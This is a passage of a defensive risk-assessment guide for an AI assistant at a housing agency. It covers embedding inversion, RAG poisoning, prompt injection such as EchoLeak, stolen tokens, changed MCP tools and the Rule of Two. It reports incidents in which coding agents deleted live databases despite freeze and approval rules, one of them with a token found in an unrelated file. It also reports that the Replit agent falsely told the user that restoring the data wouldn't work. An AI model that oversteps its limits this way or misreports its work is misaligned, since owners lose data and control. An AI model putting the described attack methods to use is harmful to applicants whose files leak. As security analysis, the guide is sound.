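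Dishonest applicants are in a weaker position than most of these attackers because they can't see the assistant's reply or revise the same letter 64 times without attracting attention. They may still be able to rehearse on the same language model through their own account, but they would have to guess the agency's system prompt and tools. The agency should therefore treat the rates for fixed attacks as too optimistic and those for adaptive attacks as pessimistic.

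The main measures against prompt injection at the model are stripping hidden text from uploads, marking outside content in the prompt, filtering inputs and outputs, and choosing a model that has done well against adaptive attacks. None of them justifies rating the likelihood of a successful injection as zero. In their case study, Van hamme and colleagues kept that likelihood at "high" even after adding other controls, because the agent's job included reading customers' emails. They reduced the risk by limiting what the agent could do after an injection, which depends on its tool permissions.

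### The nearest entries in MAGERIT

An analyst who uses ITSRM² without adding new threats has to record all of these under existing MAGERIT entries. Most have a reasonable match, but the analyst should write down what the entry leaves out, because the choice of measures often depends on it.

| Threat | Property | Nearest MAGERIT entry | What the entry fails to express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Confidentiality | Unauthorised access | The thief gains a working model on which to rehearse attacks unobserved |
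| Copying through queries | Confidentiality | Misuse of resources | Each query is legitimate, and the loss comes from the total |
| Recovery of training data | Confidentiality | Disclosure of information | Data can emerge in ordinary answers after the owner has deleted the original |
| Leak of prompts through shared systems | Confidentiality | Traffic analysis | Another customer can observe response times without intercepting any traffic |
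| Poisoned training data | Integrity | Deliberate alteration of information | The attack happens before the agency obtains the model, and its effect stays hidden until a trigger appears |
| Tampered model file | Integrity, then confidentiality and availability | Manipulation of programs | Staff may treat the file as data, although loading it can run code |
| Unannounced version change | Integrity | Errors in software maintenance or updates | The supplier may have made no error, and the customer may have no record of a change |
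| Exhausted quota or runaway cost | Availability | System failure through exhaustion of resources | The supplier's system may keep running while the customer loses access or money |
| Withdrawal of a version | Availability | Interruption of essential services | The loss is permanent, and the replacement behaves differently |
| Prompt injection | Integrity and confidentiality | Social engineering | The target is software, which an attacker can test repeatedly and the agency can't reliably train to refuse |

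## Threats to the vector store

The housing agency's vector store inherits its value from the case files. Backups repeat its passages, embeddings and metadata on other disks. The embedding model produces 1,024 numbers per passage at 4 bytes each, so the embeddings take up

$$200{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times 4 = 819{,}200{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 819 MB. At an average of 1,000 characters per passage, the text adds another 200 MB. A thief can therefore carry off most of what 10,000 case files say in about one gigabyte, and an alert designed to catch someone copying 26 GB of model weights could miss it.

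### Recovering text from embeddings

Anyone who copies the whole store can read the passages directly. The embeddings become a target when they are separated from the text, for example when an organisation sends only embeddings to a hosted database. Administrators may consider them anonymised because a person cannot read a list of 1,024 numbers.

*Embedding inversion* means reconstructing a text from its embedding. Early attacks recovered some of the words but not their order. The first strong results came from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023), which introduced a program called Vec2Text. Vec2Text guesses the text, embeds the guess with the same embedding model and uses the difference between the result and the stolen embedding to correct the guess. It repeats this up to 50 times. The attacker needs to be able to query the embedding model but doesn't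 need its weights.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied Vec2Text to newer commercial embedding models, with at most five rounds of correction.

| Test | Texts | Embedding model | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | GTR-base | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues | Web passages, about 32 tokens | OpenAI ada-002 | 60.9% |
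| Morris and colleagues | Web passages, about 81 tokens | OpenAI ada-002 | 8.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | Clinical notes, 32 tokens | GTR-base | 26% (but 89% of full names) |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Health-related prompts, 60–80 characters | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Health-related prompts, 60–80 characters | Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | General prompts, 60–80 characters | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% |

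Elaasar and Lopes used fewer rounds and a simpler search, so their lower rates from 2026 don't show that newer embedding models are safer. Longer passages are clearly harder to recover, though. The agency's passages have roughly 250 tokens each, so an attacker would rarely recover an entire passage word for word. But a name and a diagnosis are enough to harm an applicant, and the clinical notes show that an attacker can recover names even when the rest of the reconstruction is wrong.

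Vec2Text needs separate training for each embedding model. This took Elaasar and Lopes about 62 hours on five graphics processors for the OpenAI model. Later attacks need less preparation:

- *ALGEN* (2025) trains a text generator on the attacker's own embeddings, then uses a few leaked samples to learn how the victim's embeddings map onto them. Earlier attacks needed between 100,000 and 5 million samples.
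- *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) uses one method for all embedding models. On emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, it reports that more than 80% leaked sensitive information, whichever embedding model had processed them.
- Zero2Text, which *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes, needs no training at all. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker scores them by how close their embeddings come to the stolen one.

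According to *Embedding Inference Attack*, all the attacks it compared require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. The agency can't keep attackers from accessing its embedding model, because anyone can download it.

The agency should therefore apply the same access rules and encryption to embeddings as to the text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds, arguing that the GDPR's definition of pseudonymised data doesn't fit embeddings of personal records.

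Two further measures are meant to make stolen embeddings less useful. The first is adding a little random noise, which Morris and colleagues found cut Vec2Text's reconstruction score to 13% of its original value while reducing search quality by only 2%. They tested the noise only against Vec2Text, their own attack. The second is encryption that still allows similarity search. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 defence papers, cites an experiment in which such encryption lowered a reconstruction score from 83 to 12.

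Encrypted search can still leak information through its results. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) shows that an observer can learn sensitive facts from which records a search returns together, even when the records and embeddings stay protected. If the observer knows that one record concerns a women's refuge, the records that repeatedly appear with it probably do too.

### Access rights that disappear at indexing

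In the agency's case management software, a caseworker can open only some files. The indexing job has to read all of them, so it runs under an account with access to everything. It copies the text into the vector store, but copies the access rights only if a developer has configured it to. Without those rights, the store ranks passages by similarity alone, and a caseworker who asks about rent arrears may receive a passage from a neighbour's file.

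Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured how often this happens. They put documents from three fictional departments, 100 from each, into a shared system and sent 300 queries in which a user from one department asked about another's material. Without an access filter, 98% to 100% of the queries returned at least one forbidden passage. With a filter, none did. For a query $q$ from user $u$, the filtered search should return

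$$\{\, d : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \ \text{ and } \ u \text{ may read } d \,\}$$

where $d$ is a passage and $\theta$ is the minimum relevance. The filter also stopped all 90 attempts to obtain another department's data by prompt injection, because its decision doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt. It added about 19 milliseconds to a search, compared with several seconds for the model's answer.

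Some databases search for similar passages first and leave the application to discard forbidden ones afterwards, which can remove most or all of the results. Suppose a caseworker may open 5% of the agency's cases and the store returns the 20 most similar passages. If access rights are unrelated to similarity, only one permitted passage remains on average, and the chance that none remains is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Arceo and Narsing saw this effect in a test with artificial embeddings, where the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top five fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000. No data leaked, but people will be tempted to switch the filter off if the assistant keeps finding nothing. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend databases that apply the filter during the search.

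An alternative is to build a separate index for each group of users. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) recommends separate indexes where users may see only a small part of the data, and a shared index with filtering after the search where they may see most of it. With separate indexes, however, a passage available to five groups has to be stored five times, which also makes it harder to delete.

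For the agency's filter to work, three things have to be true:

- Every passage carries the information that determines who may read it. The store already has case numbers, so the filter can look up the access rights for each case.
- The application passes on the identity of the caseworker. The agent searches through its own account, which may see all passages, so a filter that checks only that account would let everything through. The model mustn't be able to set this value, or a hidden instruction could change it.
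- The rights are current. If the store keeps its own copy and updates it every night, a caseworker who loses access to a case at nine in the morning can still search it all day.

Even a correct filter can't stop every disclosure. Passages retrieved for earlier questions remain in the conversation, so the application should check them again when a user's rights change. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also warns that models can infer sensitive information by combining individually harmless fragments. One passage might mention that an applicant has moved to a town, and another that the agency sends her post to a charity there. A caseworker with access to both could have made the connection, but the assistant might make it without being asked.

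The simplest measure would be to limit each search to the published guidance and the passages from the current case, about 20 on average. Caseworkers could then no longer look up how colleagues decided similar cases, unless the agency built a separate collection of decisions without personal details.

### Shared and exposed databases

When several customers share one hosted vector database, a missing filter exposes their data to each other. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared two designs with 1,000 queries each. A bug leaked another customer's data in 0.2% of queries when the application applied the filter, and no data leaked when the database engine enforced the separation. At that rate, an office that runs 500 searches a day would see about one leak a day. An agency that rents a shared store should ask the supplier whether the application or the database engine enforces the separation,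 and could pay for its own database if the answer is vague.

Some vector databases have no protection. The security company UpGuard (2025) examined installations of Chroma, an open-source vector store that administrators can set up without a login. If a database without a login is reachable from the internet, anonymous users can read and change its contents. UpGuard found that exposed Chroma databases are much rarer than exposed databases of older kinds but are growing in number. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) reports that one exposed store made documents about uranium mining searchable by anyone.

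A product's default settings may leave the vector store exposed. Older versions of Milvus, another open-source vector database, opened a management port that accepted commands without a login, even if an administrator had set a strong password for the main port. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26190*, an entry in a Croatian vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and lists versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 as the first to fix it.

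These are ordinary database problems, and the usual remedies apply: requiring a login on every port, keeping the database off the public internet, installing updates promptly, and scanning the network from outside. The danger is that a project team will set up the store for a trial without the agency's database administrators knowing. Listing the store in the asset register, with an owner, makes that less likely.

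### Planted passages

Prompt injection gives the model an instruction, but a planted passage can also do harm just by stating something false. An applicant's letter might contain the sentence "Since July, the income limit for a two-person household has been €2,900." A filter that detects instructions would not flag this sentence, and the assistant might use the false figure in a draft decision.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identified two conditions for such an attack. The search has to return the attacker's passage for the chosen question (the retrieval condition), and the passage has to lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). The two can conflict, because a copy of the question would rank very high but wouldn't contain an answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition. When the attacker knew nothing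 about the retrieval system, the retrieval part was the question itself.

An attack that planted five texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer for 97% of questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set. The attacker couldn't read the store or query the model. An applicant is in much the same position and can easily guess what the caseworker will ask, since almost every case involves checking whether the applicant's income is below the limit.

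Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, points out that evaluations like the one behind the 97% figure retrieved only five texts per question, so planted texts could fill the entire context. The model then had no correct text to compare them with. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack in their own setup and got a success rate of 62%. When they added more texts with the correct answer to the store, the rate fell to 11%.

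This protection is uneven in the agency's store. Several pages of guidance probably state the income limit, so the store would hold correct figures alongside a false one. But an applicant's own income may appear in only one document, a payslip the applicant supplied.

Attackers can also plant a single, more persuasive text instead of five. Korn tested a planted document that claimed many outdated sources were wrong and that the latest data confirmed the attacker's answer. Four system designs using the same model each answered 921 questions. The attack succeeded in 81.9% of cases against a plain system, which retrieves ten passages and answers once, and in 24.4% against a recursive system, in which the model works through all the material on a topic piece by piece. A third design, in which several copies of the model debate the evidence, gave no answer to 41.4% of questions even without an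 attack. Korn's attacker didn't adapt the text to each design, so the recursive system's advantage might shrink against an attacker who did.

Published tests overstate the performance of filters that check each retrieved passage. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports that the code for PoisonedRAG puts the target question word for word at the start of every planted text, which makes the texts easy to spot. At least 8 of the 21 published evaluations Kumar and Sahaym examined used texts of this kind. When they deleted the question and changed nothing else, the search still returned 93% of the texts, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. An agency that buys such a filter should test it with planted texts it has written itself and count how many honest letters the filter blocks.

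The more dependable measures limit which texts the assistant can use for each type of question. The agency already keeps its guidance in a separate collection, so it can set the software to search only that collection for questions about rules. For facts about a person, the assistant should show the source of each figure and whether the applicant or the agency wrote that source. Staff should also approve every change to the guidance collection, because one false passage there could affect all applications.

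Someone with write access to the store has an easier route, because they can rewrite a passage directly or attach it to another case number. Comparing a sample of passages with their originals every week would reveal such tampering, as well as accidental damage from a faulty indexing job.

### Refusals and rebuilding

A planted passage can also stop the assistant from answering. Zhang and colleagues tested texts that make a model reply "I don't know" to a chosen question. The simplest attack, a planted instruction to refuse, succeeded for 85% of questions on the original test set but only 3% after they added more correct texts. An applicant who wants to delay a fraud check might write that, for legal reasons, the assistant must not discuss the case. The servers would show no fault, and the caseworker might assume that the file contained nothing useful. Counting refusals per case would help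 the agency notice such an attack.

Availability also suffers if the agency replaces its embedding model, because it must then convert every passage again. The computing cost is small. At 250 tokens per passage, the store contains 50 million tokens, which would cost $5 to convert at the 2023 price Morris and colleagues quote for OpenAI's service ($0.0001 per 1,000 tokens). Even a Raspberry Pi would finish in a little over four days at the speed reported in *Signed but Steerable*.

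The work around the conversion takes longer than the conversion itself. Searches will return different passages, so the agency has to repeat its tests and adjust any similarity thresholds. It also needs the text of every passage, because it can't simply convert the old embeddings into new ones. The safest procedure is to build the new index alongside the old one and compare their results on typical questions before switching over. The agency should keep a copy of the old embedding model until it has deleted the old index.

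### Deleting a case from every copy

Suppose the agency grants an applicant's request to erase their case under Article 17 of the GDPR, and a records clerk deletes it from the case management software. The agency's indexing job only adds new documents, so the case's passages and their embeddings stay in the vector store, and the assistant can still quote the passages. More copies may remain in backups and in the conversation history.

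Deleting passages from a vector store may not remove their embeddings from disk. Many vector databases use an index called HNSW, a graph that links each embedding to its nearest neighbours. Removing an embedding would break those links, so the software often marks the record as deleted and leaves it out of search results. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 records into Chroma and deleted 500. The database no longer returned those records, but all 500 embeddings were still in its index file. The HNSW index they tested in FAISS, a widely used search library, has no delete function. They couldn't read the files of Weaviate, a third product, but its disk use grew after the deletion.

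Chakraborttii and colleagues then ran Vec2Text on deleted embeddings. They recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of locations from 98 biographies of living people, but almost nothing from real intensive-care notes. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the latter result to the inversion model's lack of training on medical text, so it is weak evidence of what a better-prepared attacker could do. Backups increase the risk because someone who steals one now can keep it until better attacks are available.

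Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when a record must be deleted. In their tests, this reduced the recovery of personal details to zero. It works on backups too, as long as they don't contain the key. The agency would have to encrypt the passage text in the same way and destroy the key properly. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that deleting a key from an ordinary SQLite database can leave it readable on the disk.

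A simpler procedure would suit most organisations:

1. Delete all passages with the case number from the store on the same day as the original, then search for the number to confirm that none remain.
2. Rebuild the index from the remaining passages at regular intervals, for instance every month, and destroy the old index files.
3. Set a maximum age for backups. If the agency keeps them for 90 days, it can't call a deletion complete until 90 days after the last index containing the case has gone.
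4. Keep a list of deleted case numbers outside the backups and apply it after every restore, or the restore will bring the cases back.
5. Search the conversation history and logs for the same case number.

The list in step 4 should contain nothing but numbers and dates, since it will outlive the cases.

### Vector stores in OWASP's list and in MAGERIT

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks of applications that use language models. One of them, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, covers unauthorised access, leaks between users who share a store, embedding inversion and poisoned data. It also covers changes in the model's behaviour, such as answers that become more factual but less sympathetic. OWASP recommends access controls that the store itself applies, checks on incoming data, classification of combined data, and retrieval logs that nobody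 can alter. The entry is a useful checklist, but it doesn't mention copies left after deletion or the work of changing the embedding model.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the entry dropped from eighth to ninth place in the 2026 edition, with its scope unchanged. The ranking is based mainly on a community vote, which OWASP checked against a collection of 7,714 incidents. The ranking covers all kinds of language model applications, many of which hold nothing as sensitive as a housing applicant's file, so the agency shouldn't lower its ratings because the entry dropped.

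For an analyst who uses ITSRM², these are the nearest MAGERIT entries.

| Threat | Property | Nearest MAGERIT entry | What the entry fails to express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding inversion | Confidentiality | Disclosure of information | Staff may consider the data unreadable, and attacks can improve after the theft |
| Access rights lost at indexing | Confidentiality | Unauthorised access | The user bypasses no control, because the copy never had one |
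| Leak between customers of a shared store | Confidentiality | Disclosure of information | An innocent question can return another customer's data |
| Database open to the internet | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Configuration errors | The unsafe setting may be the product's default |
| Planted passage | Integrity | Deliberate alteration of information | The attacker adds a document through a permitted route and alters none |
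| Passage that causes refusals | Availability | Denial of service | One document is enough, and every server keeps running |
| Change of embedding model | Availability | Errors in software maintenance or updates | A correct update makes the existing embeddings useless for search |
| Data that survives deletion | Confidentiality | Disclosure of information | The agency's records show that the data no longer exists |

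## Threats that work through tool permissions

The housing agency's assistant can change a case file or send an email only because somebody gave it permission. An attacker who can use that permission doesn't have to break into the case management software, because the software is designed to carry out authorised requests.

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, is an obvious checklist for threats that work through tool permissions. Van hamme and colleagues consulted it when they built their attack trees. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), which also cites the list, sorts attacks and failures into eight classes, including prompt injection, identity abuse, compromised suppliers and tool misuse.

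### The parts of a permission

An assessor needs a more detailed description of the agent's email permission than "the assistant can send email", which is how most people at the agency would describe it.

| Part | Question | The agency's email permission |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whose account acts, and for whom? | The agent account, for every caseworker |
| Tool | Through which program? | The email tool |
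| Action | What may it do? | Send messages, but not read or delete them |
| Resources | What can it act on or reach? | Any address, with any content |
| Conditions | What has to happen first? | Nothing |
| Duration | When does the permission end? | 31 March 2027 |

The tool and the action look narrow here, but the resources and conditions leave the permission wide open.

How much a tool can do depends largely on the inputs it accepts. A tool that takes a case number and a new income can only change the income recorded for a case. A shell tool takes any command the computer can run, so an agent with only this tool may be able to read files, delete them and use the network. A tool called "run report" is nearly as broad if it accepts database queries as free text.

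Permissions also commonly grow when programs share a service account. If the agency's indexing job and its agent used the same account, that account would need the job's permission to read every document and the agent's permission to change cases, so each program could do both. An investigator who found a strange update in the logs couldn't tell which program had made it.

Some credentials can do more than the people who created them realised. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, created a token for adding and removing web domains at its hosting company, Railway. (This kind of token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password, not a unit of text that a model processes.) The Daily WTF, a website about software mishaps, quotes PocketOS's founder as saying that the token had "blanket authority" over Railway's programming interface, including the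 power to delete storage, and that nothing had warned PocketOS of this. An assessor should therefore determine a token's scope from the access rules or by trying it in a test environment, because the request form records only its intended use.

A permission can also be technically correct and still exceed the task. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount are both within its limits, but renewing the subscription would commit the organisation to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Ideally, then, an action should pass three tests:

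$$\text{allowed actions} = R_{\text{agent}} \cap R_{\text{user}} \cap R_{\text{task}}$$

Here, $R_{\text{agent}}$ is what the agent's account may do, $R_{\text{user}}$ is what the person making the request may do, and $R_{\text{task}}$ is what the request requires. In the housing agency, the agent may read 10,000 cases and a caseworker perhaps 500, while a typical request concerns one. The agency currently enforces only $R_{\text{agent}}$.

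### Outsiders who steer the agent

The dishonest applicant has no account in the case management software, but the assistant does, and it reads the applicant's letters. Security engineers call this a *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. In the classic example, a compiler is allowed to write to a billing file that its users can't change. If a user names that file as the output destination, the compiler overwrites the bills. A programmer can fix this by making the compiler check the user's rights before it writes. This fix is harder to apply to an agent, because the prompt mixes text from several people and the model's request doesn't reliably show whose text prompted it.

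EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a well-documented vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. The attacker only had to send the employee an email (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). Its instructions were worded like an ordinary business request, which got them past Microsoft's injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. It then placed confidential data in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out through a Microsoft service that the software's security settings trusted.

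Aim Security discovered the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but didn't complete it until May. The company told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is evidence that such an attack could work on a widely used product, but not that criminals had used it.

The severity of the flaw is open to interpretation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The flaw was also awkward to classify: *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it under command injection, a category that predates language models.

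Copilot couldn't send emails on its own. The data left when an answer was displayed, and an administrator would be unlikely to list displaying an answer as a permission. The housing agency should check whether its chat window loads images or other content from outside addresses and, if so, record that as a way for data to leave. Copilot could also read only what the employee could. If the housing assistant used each caseworker's rights instead of its own, a similar attack would expose fewer files, but it could still succeed.

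Shadowleak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, worked in a similar way, except that the request carrying the data came from the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the customer's monitoring might therefore detect nothing. The housing agency itself runs the application around its model, so it can log outgoing requests. If it moved to an agent hosted by a supplier, it would need access to the supplier's logs.

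### Stolen credentials

Someone who steals the agent account's token can call the case management software without going through the model, so the system prompt and the injection filters offer no protection.

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens on a large scale. Drift, a website chatbot made by the sales software company Salesloft, held tokens for connecting to many customers' Salesforce accounts, where those companies keep records about their own customers. According to a statement quoted by CyberScoop, the attackers got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

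*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's advisory on the thefts, reports that the attackers exported large amounts of Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August, then searched it for passwords and access keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the attackers also held tokens for other services that customers had connected, such as Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft Azure.

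One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August, and over the next few days they counted records and checked how much data they could request. On 17 August, they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August. It found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, which can happen when customers paste them into support requests. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

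Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone manipulated the chatbot's model. The case is still relevant to AI assistants because they become more useful as they reach more systems, and each connection usually needs a stored credential. Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack, quoted by Krebs on Security, calls the result "authorization sprawl". Attackers who use legitimate tokens to move between systems often go unnoticed because they stay within the access the tokens allow.

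For each permission, the housing agency should therefore record where the credential is stored, who else holds a copy and how long the credential lasts. The permission to send email ends on 31 March 2027, but the agent's token could expire after an hour or remain valid long after that date. The case files may also give a thief access to other agencies' websites, if caseworkers have put logins for those sites in their notes.

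### Tools that change after approval

Many agents connect to their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. It gives the agent's application a list of each tool's name, description and expected inputs, which the application passes to the model. Whoever runs the server can later change both the list and what the tools do.

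A changed tool description can carry the kind of prompt injection that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe, and may affect how the model uses other tools.

Suppose the housing agency connects an address checker from an outside company. The tool takes a house number and postcode and returns the full address, so the head of casework approves it as harmless. Six months later, the company changes the tool's description to request the applicant's name, date of birth and reason for moving, "to improve matching". The model starts sending these details, although no administrator at the agency has changed a permission and the list of approved tools looks the same.

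Well-meant changes can also create risk. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connection the ability to write, and recommends blocking new actions until the responsible owner has reviewed them. The agency can do this by storing a hash of each tool's name, description and inputs when it approves the tool, and refusing to use the tool if the hash no longer matches.

This would catch the new description of the address checker, but not a server that keeps its description and starts to store or pass on the addresses it receives. The agency could prevent that by running a fixed version of the server on its own machines, if the company offers one. Otherwise, the agency has to limit what the tool receives and assume the company could keep all of it. OpenAI gives no figures on how often tools change in harmful ways, so the agency's first rating of this threat will be a guess.

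### Destructive mistakes

An agent can also do serious damage when nobody is attacking it. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the system was under a freeze meant to prevent changes, and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it manually.

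Both the freeze and the approval rule failed because the agent still had the technical ability to change the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan.

The PocketOS token led to a similar incident on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume, using the domain token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion also removed its backups.

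Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway says the AI coding agent's request to delete PocketOS's production database carried a valid token, so Railway's interface treated it as an authorised command. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway later recovered the data, according to a daily.dev summary of the company's account. Railway now keeps anything deleted through the interface for 48 hours.

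Van hamme and colleagues describe a hypothetical error that would be harder to spot than the loss of a whole database. A developer asks an agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but omits the "unpaid" condition, so it also cancels paid bookings, and the system begins to issue refunds. Similarly, a caseworker at the housing agency might ask the assistant to enter a rent increase for all tenants of one landlord, and the assistant might include the tenants of another landlord with the same surname.

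The agency could make such errors less harmful by limiting each request to one case and keeping every earlier value of a field so that staff can reverse changes. In ITSRM², it should enter mistakes and attacks as separate scenarios, even if both produce the same wrong figure, because the method rates accidental and deliberate threats differently.

### Permissions in combination

Each of the housing assistant's permissions is easy to justify on its own, but because the assistant can both read cases and email anyone, an applicant could use hidden instructions to make it send out other people's files. Each ITSRM² triplet includes only one supporting asset, so an analyst who works through the triplets one by one could miss this threat.

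Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. Four tools can be combined in $2^4 - 1 = 15$ ways, counting each tool on its own, and ten tools in 1,023. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a shortcut. It asks whether an agent has any of three properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

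Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these within a session. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as approval by a person. The rule draws on a similar policy for the Chromium browser and on what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

The housing assistant has all three properties. Searching passages and reading cases each provide A and B, since the files contain private data and documents that applicants wrote. Sending email provides C, and updating a case provides B and C. Starting a new session for every request wouldn't help, because the assistant could retrieve the same letter again.

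| What an applicant's hidden instructions could cause | Permissions needed | Single permission whose removal prevents it | Removal that wouldn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email with another person's file to an outsider | Search or read; send email | Send email | Read cases, because a search still returns passages from other files |
| Higher or lower income in a case file | Search or read; update a case | Update a case | Send email |
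| New contact address, so that the next letter goes to a stranger | Search or read; update a case | Update a case | Send email |
| Case data in the address of an image that the chat window loads | Search or read | None | Send email |

The last row describes an attack like EchoLeak. To prevent it, the agency would have to stop the chat window from loading outside content, because removing either reading permission would leave the other in place.

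Removing the agent's permission to send email is the cleanest solution, but the agency would lose a useful function. A likely compromise is to restrict the email tool to addresses already in the case file. However, the agent can edit any field, so hidden instructions could make it add an address and then write to it. The list of permitted addresses therefore has to come from fields that the agent can't change.

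Even then, a dishonest applicant's own address is on the list for their case, so an assistant that can still read every case could send them a neighbour's file. The agency would also have to limit the assistant's searching and reading to the current case. Hidden instructions in a letter could then expose only the file that contains the letter. This is a much smaller problem, although the file might include notes about a fraud investigation.

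In their case study, Van hamme and colleagues also found that several restrictions were needed. Isolating the agent's shell from the network blocked one route for leaking customer data, but the email tool ran outside the isolated area and could still send data out. An attacker could also hide data in a link or image address in the agent's reply. They therefore recommended a list of permitted email recipients and a filter for link and image addresses in replies.

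Meta describes its rule as a supplement to the principle of least privilege, under which an account gets only the rights it needs. It notes that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. For example, nothing in the published accounts of the PocketOS deletion points to an outsider's text in the agent's input, so an agent with only B and C could have done the same damage. Meta also excludes less severe effects of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer, so a misleading draft decision would remain possible.

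### Measures and their limits

*Narrow scopes* have the clearest support. In the Drift thefts, the attackers also had tokens for an email integration, but Larsen and colleagues report that these could open only the accounts that customers had specifically connected. In the booking example from Van hamme and colleagues, a read-only database role would prevent the wrong cancellations completely. OpenAI advises enforcing such limits as close as possible to the affected system. Under this advice, the housing agency's case management software should itself reject an update to the wrong case, regardless of the model's system prompt.

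*Short-lived credentials* offer limited protection. OpenAI recommends credentials that are valid briefly and only for a particular task and resource, and Cloudflare began replacing its integration credentials every week. The attackers spent about four and a half days in Cloudflare's Salesforce system before the export, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had roughly a 65% chance ($4.5 / 7$) of happening during those days. But if the new credential had gone to the same supplier, the attackers might have stolen it too. Credentials that expired hourly would have interrupted their preparations, but an export that takes three minutes fits within an hour. The Hacker News also reports that the attackers took refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire.

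Short token lifetimes therefore work best with other limits. Cloudflare recommends accepting connections only from known network addresses, so that a stolen token is useless elsewhere. The housing agency could also cap how many cases the agent account may read. At ten cases per second, a thief could copy all 10,000 cases in about 17 minutes. A cap of 200 per hour would stretch this to 50 hours and give the agency time to notice. The agency would then need to stop the agent and revoke its credentials as separate steps because, as OpenAI points out, ending a task may leave a token valid, and revoking a token doesn't stop work already under way.

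*Approval steps* work only if software enforces them, as the Replit deletion shows, and if people read what they approve. Meta notes that a design that follows its rule can still fail, for example if a user blindly confirms a warning. This is likely when malicious updates are rare. Suppose a caseworker confirms 30 updates a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. The caseworker would see a malicious update about once every 333 working days, after confirming thousands of harmless ones.

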